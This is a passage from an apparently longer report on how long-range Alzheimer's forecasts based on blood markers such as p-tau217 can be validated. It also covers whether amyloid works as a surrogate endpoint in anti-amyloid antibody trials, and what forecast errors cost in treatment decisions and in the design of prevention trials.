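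Trares and colleagues also report a blood test for misfolded amyloid that seemed to work better at long range, but the difference could easily be chance. Its AUC was 0.75 for early cases of Alzheimer's dementia and 0.85 for late ones. The late figure is based on 24 cases, which gives it a margin of error of about 0.10 either way.

Stored blood can't show whether a forecast is calibrated for people who are 70 now. The women in the American study gave blood when no drug could clear amyloid, and people born later may develop dementia at a different rate. In the same study, p-tau217 was associated with later MCI in White women but not clearly in Black women (hazard ratio 1.19, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.52). Shadyab and colleagues suggest that vascular disease or inaccurate cognitive tests could explain the difference.

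Repeat measurements of the same sample had an average coefficient of variation of 11.4%. For a woman at the boundary of the top quarter (0.438 picograms per millilitre), that is an error of about 0.05, enough to move her into another risk group.

### Other places and other periods

Testing a model at another site shows whether it depends on local patients and doctors. The Amsterdam blood models did well in French memory clinics and badly in Australian volunteers, as an earlier section described. Honey and colleagues offer forecasts for one, three and five years, but the French participants had only about three years of follow-up after the blood test, so the French validation didn't test the five-year forecast.

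A model can pass a test in ten countries and still have no evidence to support its ten-year forecasts. This problem is common. The prognostic models that Xia and colleagues reviewed usually had a horizon of two to four years.

In validation by period, researchers build a model on people who joined a clinic before a certain year, then test it on people who joined the same clinic later. The Amsterdam patients arrived between 2004 and 2019, so a split at 2012 would show how much the clinic's change of MCI criteria affects the model's performance. Random cross-validation hides this effect because it puts patients from both periods into the training data.

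Testing a model on people who joined a study later than those it was trained on takes a long time when the forecast is long. To test a ten-year forecast in 2026, researchers need people who joined by 2016. If they also want a model that could have been finished by 2016, its training outcomes must come from people who joined by 2006. Frozen blood helps because laboratories can measure p-tau217 in a sample from 2006, even though the test is newer. This kind of split can show that calibration has drifted over ten years, but not whether it will drift in the same direction over the next ten.

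### The first three years of a ten-year forecast

Researchers can also score the early part of a forecast, which works well for detecting failure. If a ten-year forecast predicts 58 conversions to dementia among 1,000 people in the first three years and 100 occur, researchers know by year three that something is wrong.

Success is harder to interpret. Suppose one model assumes that people convert at 2% a year throughout, and another assumes 2% a year for three years and then 6% a year as the disease advances:

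| Model | Risk by year 3 | Risk by year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Rising rate | 5.8% | 38.1% |

A perfect result at three years supports both equally. The stored-blood studies show that this is a practical concern, since the American women in the second-highest quarter would have looked low risk in almost any early check. Early results can also favour the wrong marker, as they would have favoured p-tau217 over GFAP in Amsterdam.

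Researchers can also test part of a forecast against an intermediate event. For example, the p-tau217 clocks' estimates were close to the age at which people's blood tests turned positive, which supports the first step of the calculation. The step from a positive test to symptoms is longer and less certain.

### Simulated patients

Researchers can test a method on simulated patients whose onset dates they know. They hide the dates that a real study would miss and check whether the method recovers them. Suppose simulated people develop symptoms an average of 20 years after their blood test becomes positive, with a standard deviation of 6 years. The simulated study follows each person for exactly 20 years after the positive test, so half develop symptoms during the study. If researchers use only the people whose onset they observed, as the p-tau217 regressions did, they get an average of 15.2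 years instead of 20.

Nobody could measure that error of almost five years in real patients, because the missing onset dates would be unknown. Simulation is therefore a good way to compare methods for handling dropout, death or widely spaced visits. Spreafico and colleagues used it to show that gaps between visits can distort the AUC.

But a simulation contains only what its designers put in. If they assume that everyone's p-tau217 rises along the same curve, a clock that makes the same assumption will do well. That result would show that the clock's calculations are correct, but not whether p-tau217 follows the same curve in real people.

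### What an autopsy can confirm

An autopsy can establish whether someone had the disease that a forecast assumed. Researchers have used autopsies mainly to check scans. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies of people scanned near the end of life. Amyloid PET was positive in 88 to 98% of those whose autopsies showed moderate or frequent plaques, and negative in 80 to 95% of the others. A larger share of positive scans would be wrong in a younger group, where fewer people have plaques.

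Autopsy is most useful for explaining errors in long-range forecasts. A model might predict Alzheimer's dementia at 80 for a person who develops dementia at 80 and dies at 86. If the brain contains Lewy bodies and few plaques, the predicted date was right by luck. Researchers who recorded only "dementia" would count the forecast as a success.

A fair test would compare the disease predicted at the start of a study with the disease found at autopsy, and use the clinical record to date the first symptoms. An autopsy can't establish when symptoms began, and plaques in the brain don't prove that the person ever had symptoms. People who agree to donate their brains may also differ from everyone else, and the first autopsy results come from those who die early in the study.

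### When can a marker stand in for decline?

A surrogate outcome is a marker that researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, which can shorten a trial by years. Chen and colleagues, a group led from Biogen, which developed one of the antibodies discussed below, explain that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fully approve a drug based on a marker known to predict clinical benefit. If the marker is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the FDA can grant accelerated approval, a provisional route for serious diseases.

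In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict standard for surrogates. It has four conditions:

- The treatment changes the marker.
- The treatment changes the outcome.
- The marker predicts the outcome.
- Among people with the same marker level, the outcome no longer depends on whether they had the treatment.

The last condition is the demanding one. In symbols:

P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

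Suppose that treated and untreated patients end a trial with the same amyloid level, but the treated patients decline by 1.0 point and the untreated patients by 1.5. Something other than amyloid must account for the half-point gap. It could be another effect of the drug, or a difference between the kinds of patient who reach that level with and without treatment. If a trial shows no gap, it may have been too small to detect one.

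Forecasting uses only the third condition, and a marker can meet it without meeting the others. *A call for better reporting of trials using surrogate primary endpoints* notes that a disease can harm patients through pathways that don't involve the marker. Chen and colleagues cite the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, which regulators approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats predict death after a heart attack, but in a later trial more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

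In Alzheimer's disease, amyloid may start a process that later continues without it. *Substantial Doubt Remains about the Efficacy of Anti-Amyloid Antibodies* (Digma, Winer and Greicius, 2023) discusses the first amyloid vaccine, whose trial was stopped after some participants developed brain inflammation. Several people who responded strongly to the vaccine had very few plaques at autopsy, but had died with end-stage dementia and extensive tau tangles. The vaccine could still have slowed their decline, but an autopsy would not show this.

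A marker can also be a poor predictor of decline but a valid surrogate for the effect of treatment. Once symptoms have begun, an amyloid scan does little to predict how fast an untreated patient will decline, but removing the amyloid might still slow the decline. Evidence that a marker works as a surrogate for treatment effects therefore does not validate a forecast of what will happen without treatment.

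### Comparing whole trials

Because Prentice's conditions are so hard to establish in one trial, researchers now usually compare many. For each trial, they plot the drug's effect on the marker against its effect on the outcome, both relative to placebo. Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, did this for 23 trials of seven antibodies. They measured amyloid by the standardized uptake value ratio (SUVR), which compares the scan signal in the outer brain with the signal in a reference region. Decline was the change in the CDR Sum of Boxes, which runs from 0 to 18. Their fitted line was:

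Effect on CDR score = −0.03 + 1.41 × effect on amyloid

An ideal surrogate would have an intercept of zero, a slope clearly different from zero and no scatter around the line. Here the intercept was close to zero, the slope had a 95% interval of 0.60 to 2.21, and the variance around the line was 0.02. For a drug that lowered amyloid by 0.3 more than placebo, the line predicts about 0.45 points less decline, but the scatter alone makes any reduction from about 0.2 to 0.7 points plausible.

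That is good evidence for the antibodies as a group, but the relationship was too uncertain to establish for any one drug from its own trials. When Ren and colleagues used data from all the drugs to inform the estimate for each, they found a moderate relationship for lecanemab and aducanumab but still no clear one for donanemab, which had few trials. On other outcome measures, the relationship was weak (ADAS-Cog) or absent (MMSE), although fewer trials had reported those scores.

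Comparing trials also leaves room for other explanations. Between 21 and 44% of people who took aducanumab, lecanemab or donanemab in the main trials had brain swelling or bleeding on a scan. Doctors often respond by pausing the drug or ordering more scans, so patients and their families can guess that the patient is not on placebo. Since the CDR depends partly on interviews with them, that guess could make the drug look more effective. Digma and colleagues found that trials with more brain swelling also had better clinical results.

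Chen and colleagues describe a simulation that shuffled the trial results and produced a correlation above 0.7 only about 0.05% of the time. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't separate the benefit of clearing plaque from the effect of people guessing from side effects who received the drug. Drugs that clear more plaque also cause more swelling, so both explanations predict much the same pattern.

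### The donanemab analysis of October 2025

A secondary analysis of the main donanemab trial looked for a relationship between amyloid levels and clinical decline within that one trial. It covered 766 people with early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease who received donanemab and 816 who received placebo, over 76 weeks, according to Practical Neurology's *Lower Amyloid Levels after Donanemab Treatment Correlated with Slower Clinical Decline* (2025). The researchers sorted participants into ten groups by their lowest amyloid level after treatment began, then compared the groups' amyloid levels with their decline.

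| Outcome | R² across groups | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Alzheimer's Disease Rating Scale (thinking and daily function) | 0.73 | 0.37–0.97 |
| CDR Sum of Boxes | 0.87 | 0.70–0.97 |
| p-tau217 in blood | 0.86 | 0.73–0.97 |
| NfL in blood | 0.03 | 0.00–0.54 |

An R² of 0.87 sounds as if amyloid accounts for most of a patient's decline. It doesn't, because averaging removes most of the variation between patients. With 1,582 people in ten groups, each group has about 158. Suppose amyloid explains only 4% of the variation in decline between individuals, and other causes and test noise explain the remaining 96%. Averaging over 158 people shrinks that 96% to about 0.6% and leaves the 4% almost intact:

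R² across groups ≈ 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96/158) = 0.87

So a marker that explains 4% of the differences between people could produce the published figure. For an individual patient, it would narrow the range of likely decline by about 2%. In about 56% of randomly chosen pairs of patients, the one with less amyloid would have declined less.

A value of 4% is realistic, although the true figure for individuals in this trial could be higher. Digma and colleagues cite an analysis of one aducanumab trial, with the low and high doses combined, in which the correlation between individuals was 0.19. The square of that correlation is just under 4%.

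The ten groups also appear to have mixed people on donanemab with people on placebo. If so, almost everyone in the groups with the least amyloid was on donanemab, and most people in the groups with the most amyloid were on placebo. Part of the correlation would then repeat the trial's main result, that people on donanemab declined more slowly, whatever the reason. A correlation within the donanemab arm alone would avoid this problem, but people who reach a low amyloid level may have started with less amyloid and been at an earlier stage. Chen and colleagues mention this concern about a similar analysis of gantenerumab, another antibody.

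Epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer's progression* (2025) describes the analysis as post hoc and exploratory. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding that donanemab "may have slowed" decline by removing plaques. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't provide a way to predict the next ten years for a patient whose scan has cleared.

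### Aducanumab: a surrogate used before the question was settled

In 2021, the FDA had to decide how much weight to give plaque removal, with much less evidence. Biogen had run two identically designed trials of aducanumab, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that a later analysis of EMERGE found 22% less decline at the high dose than on placebo, but ENGAGE did not confirm this result.

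In November 2020 an outside advisory committee recommended against approving aducanumab by an overwhelming majority. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*, nobody asked the committee whether plaque reduction was an acceptable surrogate. The FDA then granted accelerated approval based on plaque reduction in June 2021 and gave Biogen nine years to complete a trial to confirm the benefit. Three committee members resigned after the approval.

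The agency argued that plaque removal was reasonably likely to slow decline in a disease with few treatments. Biogen's supporters could also point to larger benefits in the groups that lost more plaque. They attributed ENGAGE's failure to a few patients who declined extremely fast and to lower exposure to the full dose. Chen and colleagues later pooled the antibody trials and found a correlation of 0.78 between plaque removal and benefit, or 0.84 without the high-dose ENGAGE group.

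The critics thought this reasoning was backwards. ENGAGE was one of only two large trials that could test the surrogate, and its high-dose patients lost plaque without declining more slowly. Explanations found after a trial fails are weak evidence, and leaving out the failed group is bound to raise the correlation. RAPS, which covers drug regulation, quotes FDA statistician Tristan Massie as finding "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing". In *Aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease?*, Walsh, Merrick and colleagues (2021) warned against giving families false hope.

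Digma and colleagues later examined the high-dose patients individually and found no significant correlation between plaque removal and decline in either trial. This is weaker evidence against the surrogate than it seems, because if most patients on a high dose lose a lot of plaque, plaque removal varies little between them and a correlation is hard to detect. Noise in the CDR scores would also hide a modest effect. Biogen, Eisai and Lilly declined to give the researchers patient-level data from the main trials, which would have allowed a better test.

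Lecanemab and donanemab have since slowed decline in large trials and received full approval, so the FDA's general reliance on plaque removal as a sign of likely benefit looks better now than it did in 2021. Their results don't show that the evidence for aducanumab was sufficient. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024, before the confirmatory trial had finished.

The surrogate remains largely untested in people without symptoms, the group for whom ten-year forecasts matter most. *Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal* (Ackley, Flanders and colleagues, 2025) used data on 815 people from a 4.5-year prevention trial of solanezumab. The analysis relied on the random assignment to treatment, so that healthier people's tendency to have less amyloid would not bias the estimate. Lowering amyloid by 1 SUVR slowed decline by an estimated 0.5 CDR points a year, but the interval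 ran from 1.2 points slower to 0.2 points faster. Solanezumab had removed too little amyloid for a clear answer. Applying the same method to lecanemab or donanemab patients would be far more informative.

### Ranges that allow for missing onset dates

A forecast can include a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain one person's outcome with a given probability. If the errors of the p-tau217 clocks follow a bell curve, a median error of three years implies a 90% interval of about seven years on either side of the forecast. For someone forecast to develop symptoms at 78, the interval would run from 71 to 85, and it would apply only if that person does develop symptoms.

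Conformal methods set the width without assuming a bell curve. Researchers build a model on some participants and apply it to others whom they have kept aside. They list the errors from smallest to largest and use one near the top as the margin for new patients. With n people kept aside, a 90% interval uses the error at this position, rounded up:

Position = 0.9 × (n + 1)

With 19 people kept aside, the 18th smallest error sets the width of the range. If that error is eight years, a forecast of age 78 becomes a range of 70 to 86. This method could have corrected the badly sized ranges in TADPOLE's winning entry, provided the people kept aside resembled those in the test. It is less reliable with a small sample. Only about 20 ADNI participants had symptoms that could be used to test the clocks, so the width would depend on a single error, the second largest.

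Censoring complicates this because the error is unknown for anyone who is still well. Leaving those people out would fit the interval to those who fell ill early. One safe alternative is to give only a lower limit, such as "a 90% chance of no symptoms before 74", and to treat each person's last symptom-free visit as the onset of symptoms. Real onset can only be later, so the limit holds, but it will be much too cautious if many people left the study early.

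Newer methods give a tighter limit. They use people who joined early enough to be followed for the full period, and weight them to resemble everyone else. The weights are only as good as the information about when people joined and why they left. If hardly anyone has ten years of follow-up, no method can produce a precise ten-year limit from the data alone.

The 90% is also an average. It could be 95% for the two thirds of patients under 75 and 80% for the rest. It also depends on future patients resembling past ones so closely that nobody could tell from the data which group came first. Weighting the past patients can correct for a clinic whose patients are older, but not for a drug that nobody in the original study took.

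### What the checklists require

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item reporting checklist published in 2024, helps readers judge a prediction model. Researchers who follow it describe where and when they collected the data, define the outcome and horizon, explain how they handled missing data, and report both discrimination and calibration. They also report performance in different social groups and state whether others can obtain the code and the model.

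PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for appraising studies of prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, covering participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Reviewers use the answers to judge a study's risk of bias and whether it applies to their own patients.

Neither standard sets a minimum AUC or a minimum length of follow-up. Honey and colleagues completed the older TRIPOD checklist, so readers can work out from their report that the French test stopped at about three years, but the checklist did not require a longer follow-up. A high-risk rating has a similar limitation. All 62 studies in Vermeulen and colleagues' review were rated high-risk under the original PROBAST, so the rating doesn't help a doctor choose between them.

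### Which evidence best supports a ten-year claim?

The best substitute for waiting is to test the model on stored samples from a cohort with well over ten years of follow-up, provided the researchers finalized the model beforehand. No other substitute compares a new marker with real outcomes over the full forecast period. The evidence is stronger when the samples come from a different place than the training data.

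Validation at a different site or in a different period ranks second, and its value depends almost entirely on how long the test group was followed. Testing a ten-year forecast in a new country with three years of follow-up adds less evidence than testing it in a familiar country with twelve. Scoring the first few years of a locked forecast ranks third and is useful mainly because it can expose a bad model early.

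Autopsy ranks below these as a test of forecast timing, though it is the best check on which disease a person had. Surrogate outcomes rank lower still for an untreated person's forecast. They would rank higher for a claim that a drug will delay dementia, but the trials behind them have mostly lasted about 18 months. Simulation ranks last because it adds no new facts about patients. Conformal intervals and reporting checklists don't belong in the ranking because even a well-sized range or a complete report needs long follow-up to support it.

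## What does a wrong forecast do to treatment and planning?

Patients and doctors have to act on a forecast years before anyone can check it. The forecast may predict decline in someone who would have stayed well, or stability in someone who later declines. It may also be right about the decline but wrong about the date, which matters to someone deciding when to retire.

### What each error costs

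A false alarm can lead to treatment that has no chance of helping. Lecanemab and donanemab, the two anti-amyloid drugs now in use, slow decline. Someone who was never going to decline gains nothing from them, but still has the infusions, the repeated MRI scans and the risk of brain swelling or bleeding. Doctors confirm that a patient has amyloid before prescribing, which rules out many people whose memory trouble has another cause, but not people who have amyloid and would have stayed well anyway.

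False alarms also affect decisions outside the clinic. A woman who retires at 60 because she expects dementia loses years of salary and pension contributions, and she probably can't get the job back at 65 when she is still well.

When a forecast misses a case, the patient loses time that can't be recovered, and the chance of treatment can pass quickly. The donanemab trial TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 enrolled people with MMSE scores of 20 to 28. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (Zimmer, Sims and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 18 months on placebo, almost half of those who went on to the drug would have failed the trial's original entry criteria on their MMSE score alone.

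Legal preparation also has a deadline, because people can appoint someone to manage their money and medical care only while they understand what they are signing. At 73, Anna was only repeating questions and misplacing things, but two years later she could no longer handle her bills. If a doctor had reassured her at 73, she might have put off the paperwork.

A forecast that correctly predicts symptoms but gets the date wrong can cause either kind of harm. Suppose a man of 62 is told that symptoms will start at about 66, and he stops work at once. If they start at 74, he has to fund eight more healthy years than he expected from savings meant for something else. If he is instead told 74 and symptoms start at 66, he may still be working, with no one authorised to help him. The p-tau217 clocks had a median error of at least three years, so errors of this size would not be rare.

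The date also matters for treatment because amyloid comes back. Zimmer and colleagues estimate that after donanemab treatment it rises by 2.4 Centiloids a year. People who finished treatment within a year averaged 11 Centiloids at the three-year mark. If their amyloid rose at the estimated rate, they would pass 24.1 Centiloids, the trial's limit for a clear scan, about five and a half years later. Someone treated ten years before symptoms were due might therefore need a second course.

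### What the drugs do

*Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* (Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz, 2026) brings together results from the main placebo-controlled trials of both drugs. The participants had MCI or mild dementia and confirmed amyloid. In cells with two percentages, the second is for placebo.

| | Lecanemab, 18 months | Donanemab, 76 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Less decline than on placebo, CDR Sum of Boxes (0–18) | 0.45 points | 0.70 points |
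| Brain swelling on a scan | 12.6% vs. 1.7% | 24.0% vs. 2.1% |
| Brain swelling with symptoms | 2.8% | 6.1% vs. 0.1% |
| Small bleeds or blood deposits on a scan | 17.3% vs. 9.0% | 31.4% vs. 13.6% |
| Reactions to the infusion | 26.4% vs. 7.4% | 8.7% vs. 0.5% |
| Deaths from any cause | 0.7% vs. 0.8% | 1.9% vs. 1.1% |
| Swelling with no copies of APOE ε4 | 5.4% | 15.7% |
| Swelling with one copy | 10.9% | 22.8% |
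| Swelling with two copies | 32.6% | 40.6% |

The trials enrolled different groups of people, so the table can't show which drug is better. Neither drug made people better on average. In the lecanemab trial, scores worsened by 1.21 points on the drug and 1.66 on placebo.

Most brain swelling causes no symptoms and clears up, but it can cause confusion or seizures, and in rare cases it is fatal. Raising the dose of donanemab more gradually makes swelling less common. In a later trial, 15.6% of people on the slower schedule had swelling, compared with 24.2% on the standard one, and the drug still cleared amyloid.

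Specialists disagree about whether the benefit is large enough to matter. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* points out that donanemab's advantage was 2.92 points on its main outcome, a 144-point scale of thinking and daily function. The trial's own threshold for a meaningful change was 5 points for someone with MCI and 9 for someone with mild dementia. Zimmer and colleagues reject a similar comparison for the CDR because such thresholds describe change in one patient, not a difference between group averages. They are right about the statistics, since a small average benefit could include a large benefit for some people, but the trials don't identify those people.

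The Cochrane review *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) is the harshest recent assessment of these drugs. It covered 17 trials and 20,342 participants, according to HealthDay (2026), and described the effect on cognition at 18 months as "trivial" (quoted in Hoffman, *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review*). However, 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that their makers had withdrawn, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). An average over those trials is therefore a poor guide to the two drugs a doctor can prescribe now. The results in the table are a better guide, and they show a modest benefit with a real risk.

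### The same test in two places

Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on how often a positive forecast is right. Suppose a test is positive for 85% of the people who will develop dementia within five years (its sensitivity) and negative for 85% of those who won't (its specificity). A memory clinic and a community practice each use it on 1,000 people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI).

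| | Memory clinic | Community practice |
|---|---|---|
| Will convert | 400 | 120 |
| Converters who test positive | 340 | 102 |
| Non-converters who test positive | 90 | 132 |
| Positive results that are right | 79% | 44% |
| Converters among those who test negative | 60 of 570 (10.5%) | 18 of 766 (2.3%) |

The community practice has more false alarms because it has more people who will stay free of dementia. A doctor there who relied on the clinic's 79% would be wrong about most of the patients who tested positive.

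Whether 44% is high enough to justify treatment depends on the treatment. A doctor could reasonably advise everyone to exercise, but before taking a drug that can cause brain bleeding, many patients would want a higher chance that they need it.

### Net benefit

Net benefit is a way of putting that judgement into numbers. It gives a forecast credit for each person treated correctly and subtracts a penalty for each person treated needlessly:

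Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of converters who get treatment, FP is the number of non-converters who get it, and n is the number of people tested. The threshold p is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If p is 0.2, the penalty for each needless treatment is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so four needless treatments cancel out the benefit of one useful one. If p is 0.5, a single needless treatment cancels it out.

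In the community practice, the results are:

| Policy | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people who test positive | 0.069 | −0.030 |
| Treat everyone | −0.100 | −0.760 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

At a treatment threshold of p = 0.2, using the test is as good as treating about seven converters per 100 people with no false alarms. At p = 0.5, it is worse than treating nobody. The test becomes worse than treating nobody once the threshold exceeds 44%, the share of positive results that are right, because treating people whose risk is below the threshold does more harm than good.

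The test can also be unnecessary. In the memory clinic, even people who test negative have a 10.5% risk. If treatment were worthwhile at any risk above 5%, the clinic would do better to skip the test and treat everyone.

The threshold differs between patients. Suppose p is 0.2 for someone without APOE ε4, and that the harm of donanemab rises in proportion to the risk of swelling. Someone with two copies has 2.6 times that risk, which raises p to about 0.39. A positive result from the community practice would then only just justify treatment. (People with two copies are also more likely to convert, which would make their positive results more reliable.)

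Poor calibration can eliminate the net benefit of a model that ranks people perfectly. The first section described three groups of 100 people with true risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and a model that doubled every risk. If treatment is worthwhile at a 30% risk, doctors with the true figures would treat only the highest group, for a net benefit of 0.048. Doctors using the doubled figures would also treat the middle group, bringing the total treated to 60 converters and 140 non-converters and reducing the net benefit to zero.

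Net benefit does not account for when dementia develops. It counts a converter who would have developed dementia next month the same as one who would have developed it in almost five years, although the drug may help them to different degrees.

### Choosing people for prevention trials

Trials that aim to prevent symptoms depend on forecasts to find volunteers who are still well but likely to develop symptoms before the trial ends.

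With the test above, a trial that needed 100 conversions could enrol 833 unselected people from the community practice or 229 who had tested positive. Researchers would have to test about 980 people to find the 229, but testing someone costs far less than giving them years of infusions and scans.

Trial designers also have to forecast how many participants will develop symptoms each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers the rate of new symptoms by 30%, a trial needs about 247 people to develop symptoms. Suppose a trial enrols 2,000 people and puts half on placebo, and its designers expect 6% a year to develop symptoms without treatment. If they are right and nobody drops out, the trial will reach 247 cases after 2.6 years. If the true rate is 3%, it will take 5.2 years. If the money then runs out at 2.6 years, the trial will have about 128 cases and a 52% chance of detecting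 the benefit, so an effective drug could easily seem to fail.

Errors of this size are plausible. In the ten-year p-tau217 study, the five-year risk of impairment was 38% for people with very high levels and 24% for those with high levels. Trial designers who expected a 38% risk but recruited people with a 24% risk would wait about 1.7 times as long for the same number of events.

When a trial enrolls people at the highest possible risk, outcome events occur quickly. But many of the participants are already close to developing symptoms, so the trial no longer tests early treatment.

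TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 is the largest current test of donanemab before symptoms appear. Lilly, the drug's maker, says the trial will determine whether treatment lowers the risk of progressing to symptomatic disease. According to the registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, participants are aged 55 to 80, performed normally in a telephone memory interview, and had a p-tau result that suggested amyloid. The trial excludes anyone likely to die within about five years, which reduces the competing risk of death.

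The entry gives an expected enrolment of 2,996. About 800 of those people are in a 12-month safety study of a different dosing schedule, which leaves roughly 2,200 in the main trial. They can stay in it for up to 332 weeks, or more than six years.

The trial began in August 2021 and has stopped recruiting. Its main data collection is due to finish in November 2027, according to AI Analytics' copy of the registry record, updated in January 2026. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) described the trial in September as still under way. DataLookout's *A Study of Donanemab (LY3002813) in Participants Who Completed Study AACM* reports that an extension for some participants opened on 22 May 2026 and should finish in September 2029. The extension will measure change in the CDR Sum of Boxes over 130 weeks.

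AHEAD 3-45, which tests lecanemab in cognitively unimpaired people, addresses the forecasting problem by running two trials with different main outcomes. The main outcome is a cognitive score after 216 weeks for people with more than 40 Centiloids of amyloid, and the amount of amyloid on a scan for people with 20 to 40 Centiloids.

This design avoids waiting for people to cross a diagnostic threshold, but it still relies on a forecast. If cognition barely changes in the placebo group, lecanemab has little decline to prevent. The trial for people with less amyloid avoids that risk by measuring amyloid instead of cognition, but it then relies on amyloid as a surrogate. Someone who joined either trial in 2024 won't complete 216 weeks until 2028.

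### A three-year benefit measured against a forecast

Claims about a treatment's long-term effects can also rest on a forecast. After the 76-week placebo-controlled part of TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, Lilly offered donanemab to everyone on placebo. It then followed both groups for another 78 weeks, with no untreated group in the trial for comparison.

Zimmer and colleagues, all Lilly employees, used ADNI participants as a substitute. They found 534 with cognitive impairment and spinal fluid results typical of Alzheimer's disease, and gave more weight to those who resembled the trial participants in age, sex, APOE type and three measures of cognition and function. After weighting, the comparison with the early starters carried about as much information as 268 people would. The weighted group's decline serves as a forecast of how the trial participants would have declined without the drug.

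At three years, people who had received donanemab from the start had declined by 1.2 points less on the CDR Sum of Boxes than forecast (95% interval 0.7 to 1.7). Zimmer and colleagues convert this into a delay of 6.9 months. By then, the trial had switched most of those who continued to placebo infusions because their plaques had cleared. People who started 18 months late had declined by 0.8 points less than forecast, a delay of 5.6 months.

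Over the first 76 weeks, the ADNI group declined at about the same rate as the trial's real placebo group, which supports the forecast. But the main claim concerns the next 78 weeks, when there was no placebo group for comparison. The two groups could have diverged during that time.

The trial participants and the ADNI participants differed in ways that might matter later. ADNI collected its data in other years and places. Almost half of the selected ADNI participants had no amyloid scan, so the weighting could not include amyloid level. Every trial participant had tau on a scan, but this wasn't required in ADNI. If the ADNI participants had less tau, they would probably have declined more slowly, and the comparison would understate the drug's benefit. The trial also excluded people with severe white matter damage. If the ADNI group included more such people, the comparison would overstate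 the drug's benefit.

Dropout could greatly change the drug's apparent benefit. About 49% of the people assigned to donanemab and 54% of those assigned to placebo completed all three years. Suppose half of a treated group would worsen by 6 points and half by 2, for an average of 4. If 60% of the fast decliners and 40% of the slow ones leave, the average among those who stay is 3.6, so dropout alone makes the drug appear to reduce the decline by 0.4 points. The study's statistical model corrects for some of this by using people's scores from before they left. ADNI also loses people, so the bias depends on how dropout differs between ADNI and the study.

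Hydromethylthionine, made by TauRx, failed in a randomised trial but appeared to work when researchers compared treated patients with ADNI participants. In *What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease*, Hazan, Liu and Howard (2026) use this case as a warning about external comparisons in general.

### Early and delayed starters

Comparing people who started donanemab early with those who started late avoids the ADNI forecast altogether, because chance decided who went into which group. If the forecast was too pessimistic by half a point, the early starters' benefit would fall from 1.2 points to 0.7 and the delayed starters' from 0.8 to 0.3. The gap between them would still be 0.4. (This subtraction is approximate because Zimmer and colleagues weighted the ADNI participants separately for each group.)

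The comparison can also show whether the drug changes the course of the disease. If it does, people who start 18 months late should stay behind. If it only improves function while it acts, they should catch up.

Hazan, Liu and Howard (2026), in *Long-term extension data do not robustly support clinical disease course modification*, think the late starters caught up with the early starters. From the published graphs, they estimate that the early starters were about 0.6 points ahead at 18 months, but that both groups had worsened by about 4 points at three years. They also note that the two estimates of time saved differ by only 1.3 months, which is very little after an 18-month head start.

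Zimmer and colleagues instead measure whether people move to a worse overall CDR grade and stay there for two visits in a row. Early starters were 27% less likely to do so. *Efficacy and safety of donanemab in the European eligible population*, which excludes people with two copies of APOE ε4, reports a 29% lower risk. It argues that requiring two visits makes the result less vulnerable to random changes in scores.

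Both percentages cover the full three years, including the 18 months when one group was on placebo, so they would favour early starters even if the two groups had progressed at the same rate once everyone had access to the drug. A separate result for the second 18 months would be more informative, although it would compare only the people who had stayed in the trial and not yet progressed.

Hazan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much of the early advantage must remain, such as half. Donanemab's advantage at 76 weeks was 0.70 points, so half would be 0.35. The rough gap of 0.4 would meet that standard, but each of the two figures behind it has a margin of error of half a point, so researchers can't tell from them whether the advantage lasted. Zimmer and colleagues had set no such standard and published no direct estimate of the difference in CDR scores between the two groups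 at three years.

The makers of lecanemab have applied the same method over a longer period. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* reported a gap of 2.05 points between treated patients and the ADNI cohort after five years. The randomised part of the trial ended at 18 months, when the gap between treated patients and the placebo group was 0.45 points. The benefit may really have grown, but the comparison for the last three and a half years depends on a forecast of how patients would have declined without treatment.

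A family planning care has even less information to use. Zimmer and colleagues cite projections in which donanemab delays severe dementia by up to 0.6 years under conservative assumptions, 1.9 years under intermediate ones and 4.2 years under optimistic ones.

### Should treatment start before symptoms?

Many researchers expect the largest benefit from treating people who are still well. One reason is that amyloid may set off damage that later continues without it, so removing it early could prevent more damage. Another is that slowing the disease by the same percentage gains more time when treatment starts earlier. A drug that slows the disease by 30% would delay symptoms by three years in someone seven years away from them, but would delay dementia by about ten months in someone with MCI who is two years away from it.

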